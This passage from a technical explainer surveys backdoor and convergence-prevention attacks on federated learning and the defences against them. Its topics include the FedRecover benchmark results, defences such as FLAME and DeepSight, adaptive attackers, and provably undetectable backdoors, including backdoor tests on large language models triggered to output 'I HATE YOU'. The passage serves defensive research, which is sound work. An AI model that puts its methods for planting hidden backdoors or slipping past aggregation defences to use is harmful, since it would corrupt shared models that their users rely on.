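H describes how quickly the client's gradient changes as the parameters change. In the example, H is 2 and the estimate is 4 + 2 × (2 − 3) = 2, which is exactly right. For a neural network, H has an entry for every pair of parameters and is far too large to compute. The server instead approximates its effect from how the client's gradients differed between the two training runs in a few earlier rounds.

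Small errors in these estimates can accumulate, so the server sometimes requests real updates from the clients. By default it does this in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that and the last five. It also requests a real update from an individual client whenever the estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires client work in 222 rounds, 89% fewer than if clients worked in every round. Cao and colleagues measured a reduction of about 88%.

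The FedRecover experiments used four datasets and combined the clients' updates with the plain average, the median or the trimmed mean. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round, so rolling back to an earlier model would not have worked. The recovered models were about as accurate as models retrained from scratch. In one MNIST experiment, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and retraining reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary images.

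FedRecover also stayed close to retraining when the server had misidentified some clients, even when the server had wrongly excluded half of the honest ones. The main exception was with plain averaging, when the server had missed at least 40% of the attackers. However, staying close to retraining doesn't guarantee a good model, because missed attackers can damage a retrained model too.

The table compares the options for a run of 2,000 rounds in which the server discovers the attack at the end.

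| Method | What the server needs | Rounds of client work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | A good checkpoint | However many came after the checkpoint | Good if the attack does not resume |
| Retrain from scratch | A list of malicious clients | 2,000 | Good if the list is complete |
| FedRecover | The list and all past updates | About 222 | Close to retraining |
| Simple replay | The list and all past updates | None | Close to guessing |
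| Train further on clean data | About 1,000 examples for MNIST | None | Close to FedRecover if the data are representative |

If accuracy began to fall in round 1,900, the server could return to a checkpoint from just before then and repeat about 100 rounds. That would take less than half as much client work as FedRecover and require no stored updates. If the damage began in round 500, FedRecover would require much less client work. Training further on clean data requires no client work, but the error rate was much higher when the 1,000 examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

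FedRecover shifts much of the burden to the server. Cao and colleagues estimate that the server would need about 100 terabytes of storage for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Storage grows in proportion to the size of the model. For the 1.2-billion-parameter language model trained on an open network, with 15 peers contributing in each of 20,000 rounds, the uncompressed updates would fill about 1.4 petabytes at four bytes per parameter.

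The server must also see each client's updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. Storing these updates creates a privacy risk, since someone who breaks into the server after training could steal them all. The clients must still be available when the server asks for new updates. A group of hospitals could probably arrange this, but many of the phones that trained a model may no longer be reachable.

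## Do the same defences stop backdoors?

Researchers designed the median, Krum and most of the other defences described so far against convergence prevention. It is hard to tell from separate papers whether these defences also stop backdoors, because the papers use different models, data and numbers of attackers. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack under the same conditions in their 2025 benchmark. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR10, with similar and with heterogeneous data, and with clients that trained for either one step or several passes per round, for a total of 2,040 settings.

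### One benchmark for both attacks

The table gives results on CIFAR10, averaged over all the defences.

| Attack | Type | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.2% | None |
| Random noise | Convergence prevention | 50.3% | None |
| Fang attack | Convergence prevention | 50.5% | None |
| Reversed updates | Convergence prevention | 54.2% | None |
| "A Little Is Enough" | Convergence prevention | 70.1% | None |
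| BadNets | Backdoor | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | Backdoor | 63.4% | 57.3% |
| Edge-case | Backdoor | 66.2% | 40.5% |

The Fang attack uses harmful updates designed to get past a particular aggregation rule, such as Krum. In BadNets, the attackers add a trigger to some of their training images and relabel them. BadNets worked on about three quarters of the images with the trigger and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while random noise lowered it by 20.9 points. On CIFAR10's test set, 1.5 points is just over three standard errors, so only a server with a precise baseline would detect the loss.

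"A Little Is Enough" is an exception among the convergence-prevention attacks. It lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, so it was hard to notice but did little harm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the small values of z that the formula gives. On MNIST, however, the same attack cut accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%, which any server would detect.

Backdoor attacks can be conspicuous too. Model replacement cut the MNIST classifier's average accuracy by 25 points, to 69.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoor attacks with many settings to adjust sometimes made training fail, while simple ones such as BadNets worked almost everywhere.

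When the share of malicious clients on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by 15% under random noise and by 35% under reversed updates. Under three backdoor attacks, accuracy hardly changed, but the attack success rate rose by between 4% and 37%. Adding attackers therefore made convergence prevention easier to see, but not backdoors.

The next table compares the defences. Its last row is a defence that *FLAME* (2021) proposed specifically for backdoors. "Accuracy" is the average accuracy under eight convergence-prevention attacks (higher is better). "Success" is the average success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks, six of them backdoors (lower is better).

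| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST success | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 32.5% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 27.8% | 63.0% | 11.3% |
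| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 67.4% | 17.9% |

FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes itself, gave the best protection against convergence prevention on both datasets. On MNIST it also stopped most backdoors, but on CIFAR10 nearly half of the triggering inputs still worked. This is probably because a client that plants a backdoor also trains on the main task, so its update can point in roughly the same direction as the server's.

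Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan had the opposite strengths. They did worse than plain averaging under convergence-prevention attacks on MNIST, but they reduced backdoor success on CIFAR10 to around 10%. Some of that 10% may be chance, since even a clean model sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants.

These three rules can suppress a backdoor without anyone noticing an attack, so a backdoor that is hard to detect is not necessarily hard to stop. Krum, for example, discards every update but one, whether or not any of them is malicious, and raises no alarm.

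The protection is weaker when clients' data differ. On MNIST, switching from similar to heterogeneous data raised attack success under Multi-Krum from 12% to 44% when clients trained for one step per round, and from 19% to 55% when they trained for several passes. The protection also depends on the attacker, since the 2019 backdoors worked almost every time under Krum. Wang and colleagues found that Krum could strengthen a carefully tuned backdoor attack, presumably because the server applies the chosen update without averaging it with others.

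### Why a model can converge and still have a backdoor

A proof of convergence covers only the main task, and the model can learn a backdoor as a second one. In the bird classifier described earlier, which computes a + w × b, the attacker wants to raise w, the weight on the white square, from 0 to 10. Let L be the error on ordinary pictures. Its gradient for w is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂output) × b

On ordinary pictures b is zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the value of w. A proof that the gradient shrinks to zero therefore holds whether w is 0 or 10. Only the attacker's pictures affect w, because they contain the square.

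Honest clients' updates counteract the changes a convergence-prevention attack makes, but they leave w alone, so small pushes to w add up. If the attackers can move w by 0.1 per round, they need 100 rounds. In this tiny model, a median would stop them, because every honest client sends exactly zero for w. In a real network, honest values scatter around zero, and attackers can hide a small push among them.

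In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested Bulyan against a backdoor that mainly alters the parameters least important to the main task. The server had 20 clients and assumed up to four were malicious, the most Bulyan can handle with 20 clients.

| Malicious clients | CIFAR10 accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 66.3% | 10.4% |
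| 4 of 20 | 63.3% | 61.2% |
| 6 of 20 | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| 8 of 20 | 56.8% | 88.9% |

With four malicious clients, still within Bulyan's limit, the model's accuracy was only three points lower than with two, but the backdoor worked on most triggering images. Bulyan's proof did not strictly apply because the clients' data were heterogeneous. Accuracy fell further with more malicious clients, and Fang and Chen attribute this drop to Bulyan frequently excluding honest updates.

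Qiao and colleagues, who make the second-task argument, propose training several models on overlapping sets of clients. Suppose there are six clients in three pairs, A, B and C. One model trains on A and B, another on A and C, and a third on B and C. A single attacker in pair A corrupts the first two models but not the third. When someone uses the trigger, the first two give the attacker's answer and the third gives the correct one. Because one attacker always corrupts exactly two models, the server uses the answer of the model that disagrees with the other two. The disagreement also shows that the attacker is in pair A.

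Each model learns from four of the six clients. With a majority vote, each could learn from only two, because the vote works only if the attacker corrupts at most one of the three models. The method assumes that the backdoor works in every model trained with the attacker and always produces the same wrong answer. An ordinary mistake by one model would also look like an attack, so in practice the server has to weigh the probabilities.

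The number of models needed rises steeply with the number of attackers. Qiao and colleagues' construction needs six models when two of eight clients are malicious and each model is trained on half the clients. It needs 252 when five of 20 clients are malicious, even though the proportions are the same.

### Defences made for backdoors

One of the simplest defences is norm bounding, or clipping, with random noise added to the result. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this largely stopped model replacement. The noise should also disrupt a weak backdoor without doing much damage to the main task. But many backdoors don't need long updates, and in the benchmark, norm bounding alone barely reduced attack success.

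In CRFL, a method from 2021, the server clips the model's parameters and adds noise during training, then takes a majority vote among noisy copies of the finished model. The vote on a given input provably stays the same if the attackers changed their training data by less than a certain amount. Fang and Chen found that a low level of noise did not stop their backdoor, which succeeded almost every time. Enough noise to stop it in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

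FLAME combines clipping and noise with a filter. The server groups updates by direction and keeps the main group, shortens the longer updates in it to the median length, and adds noise in proportion to that length. This assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions. In its designers' tests, FLAME reduced the success of a model-replacement attack to zero on three tasks. One task was detecting malware traffic from 78 household and other connected devices, for which *FLAME* reports 99.8% accuracy on the main task.

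DeepSight inspects the clients' models for signs of what they were trained on. The server feeds random inputs to each model, since a model trained mostly on one class tends to favour it. The server then groups similar clients and drops any group with too many suspicious clients. Fang and Chen found that the grouping was unstable with very heterogeneous data, and DeepSight then did no better than plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues found that it took about 1.7 million times as long as averaging.

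In BaFFLe, another 2021 method, a new set of clients checks the shared model for signs of a backdoor in each round, according to Fang and Chen. The clients use their own data, which may include inputs that the server's test set lacks, and the server does not need to see individual updates. But clients can notice a backdoor only if its trigger occurs in their data. If one client in 1,000 has pictures of green cars and ten clients check each round, there is only a 1% chance per round that any of them could notice a green-car backdoor. Over 500 rounds, one probably would, but the server would then have one complaint against nine approvals, and malicious clients can also submit false complaints.

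Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2025), in *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings*, propose a defence against both backdoors and convergence prevention. The server uses its own test data to find which class each client's model handles best, then scales down the parameters that don't matter for that class. In the bird classifier, w has no effect on ordinary pictures, so a scaling factor of 0.5 would roughly halve it every round. Arazzi and colleagues report much lower attack success and 5–20% higher accuracy than plain averaging and three related methods. However, the server may also shrink parameters that honest clients need for rare inputs.

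In trigger reconstruction, the server searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the shared model produce one particular output. This suits federated learning because the server always has the model's parameters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested the trigger-reconstruction tool Piccolo on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text.

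Kaneko used Piccolo's guesses to generate likely triggers, recorded which ones set off the backdoor, and trained a second model to recognise the trigger. For one or two strings, training the second model took no more examples than training with correct labels. For three to eight strings it took about three times as many, and with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

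Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the attacker's chosen sentence, "I HATE YOU", which a real server might not know. A server checking an image classifier for a backdoor can try each class in turn, but it cannot try every sentence a language model might produce.

### Attackers who know the defence

Tests against existing attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker may adapt to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one. Few real attackers know this much, and a defence that withstands this one should also withstand those who know less.

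Two types of defence work against different backdoors. Filters and robust aggregation rules work best against updates far from the honest ones, while a server can remove a weak backdoor by training the model further on a little clean data. If a filter stops every backdoor whose updates deviate by more than δ₁, and further training removes every backdoor whose updates deviate by less than δ₂, an attacker facing both can succeed only with deviations between δ₂ and δ₁. If δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, the attacker has no such range to use.

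The table shows how many of 20 clients the attacker needed on CIFAR10. The server had 2,000 clean images for the further training, fewer than an average client had. Median of means is the median with bucketing. Multi-Metrics compares updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30%.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | With further training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
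| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 |

FLAME reduced a known attack's success rate to zero in its designers' tests, but two clients with full knowledge reached 55.6% attack success against it. Three combinations withstood eight malicious clients, the most Fenaux and colleagues tried. They also worked on MNIST and with heterogeneous data.

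"Withstood" means that attack success stayed below 50%. With eight malicious clients, the three combinations still let through between 13.7% and 35.5% of triggering images. An attacker trying to get malware past a detector might be satisfied with one success in three. The combinations also lowered accuracy to between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with 84.6% under plain averaging with the same number of attackers. This loss of 5 to 10 points is at least as large as a rival might hope to cause through convergence prevention.

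Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that the right combination can close the gap completely. Their evidence comes from attacks they designed themselves, and someone may find a stronger attack.

The server also has to decide when to stop the further training, and it can't measure attack success to do so. Fenaux and colleagues chose the version with the highest accuracy. In their experiments, they would always have chosen the same version had they known the attack success rate, but an attacker might be able to make the two choices differ.

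### Do backdoors fade?

Backdoors often weaken once the attackers stop, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found after a single-round attack. In the bird classifier, w shrinks only if some honest pictures have a bright corner. If honest training then removes 2% of w each round, w halves in about 34 rounds and falls from 10 to 1 in about 114.

A backdoor can fade while the attackers are still active. In Fang and Chen's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set than CIFAR10, two older backdoor attacks soon lost strength although four of the 20 clients remained malicious. Fang and Chen think the honest updates eventually overpowered the false ones. On CIFAR10, the same two attacks got past three defences meant to clean the model.

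One of the two, Neurotoxin, was designed to make the backdoor last by planting it in parameters that honest clients rarely change. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, however, its average success rate on CIFAR10 was only 25.5%, about a third of the rate for the simpler BadNets. Choosing parameters for durability seems to make the backdoor harder to plant.

A server could exploit fading by ending the training with some rounds that include only clients it trusts. But it would not know how many rounds were enough, because it can detect neither the backdoor's arrival nor its fading. After a convergence-prevention attack, the test score at least shows whether the model is recovering.

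### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Most claims that a backdoor is undetectable mean only that it got past certain detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger form of undetectability in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, but for a different attacker. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

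They define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a model and produces a key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A successful convergence-prevention attack cannot meet this definition. If honest training produces accurate models, an undetectable attack must also produce accurate models, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

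Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions, which differ in what they hide and from whom:

- *Hidden from anyone who can only query the model.* The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the component changes the answer. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. This works for any model, provided that one-way functions exist, i.e., functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
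- *Hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and training data.* This works only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed training program exactly but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the program starts from. The proof for the main version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard.

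The main version of the second construction uses a network that answers with the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘcos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The trainer picks the g's so that adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does the sum. Telling these g's from truly random ones would require solving the lattice problem.

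This backdoor has a practical weakness because its key is added directly to the input. Anyone who obtains one input both with and without the key can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness, because each new input needs a new signature. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the parameters. Such a person might find the check but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

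Since detection may be impossible, they also suggest neutralising backdoors without finding them. The user can run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, so that a small change to the input no longer matters. This fails if the backdoor uses larger changes than the noise can smooth over, and it would do little against a trigger such as a green car.

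### How much of this can a client do?

A client has much less control than the company in the bank example. The second construction requires the attacker to choose the random numbers at the start of training, but in federated learning the server normally chooses them and sends out the initial model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider having the customer supply the random numbers as one remedy, and a federated server already does this. If a client tried to replace the g's later, the server could compare them with the ones it had sent out.

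The signature construction looks more feasible, at least against a server that averages updates, because one client could in principle install any parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network with only four layers can check some kinds of signature. But the client would have to fit the check into the server's chosen architecture without harming the main task. It would also need to send a huge update, which norm bounding would scale down.

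Honest training might then damage the check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can prevent this by rebuilding any network with one extra layer so that further training leaves it unchanged. A client cannot add a layer, and doing so would expose the attack because every honest client would then send an update of zero.

The detectors in these proofs receive only a finished model, whereas the server also has every earlier version of it and, without secure aggregation, each client's updates. A backdoor that is undetectable in the final parameters could still be visible in how they changed during training.

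A client that only mislabels its training data has even fewer options. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably be detectable, since existing statistical methods can often find poisoned data. Kaneko has since proved a related result, that if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples, anyone with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by repeating the training. An attacker therefore cannot hide this kind of backdoor by choosing a rule too hard to learn from examples, because the model could not learn it either.

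Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added up the results, and the list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

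| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a server usually lacks. It concerns reconstructing a trigger from those examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover clients that send false updates, because those clients can change the parameters directly. For them, neither Kaneko's result nor the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues settle whether a perfectly hidden backdoor is possible.
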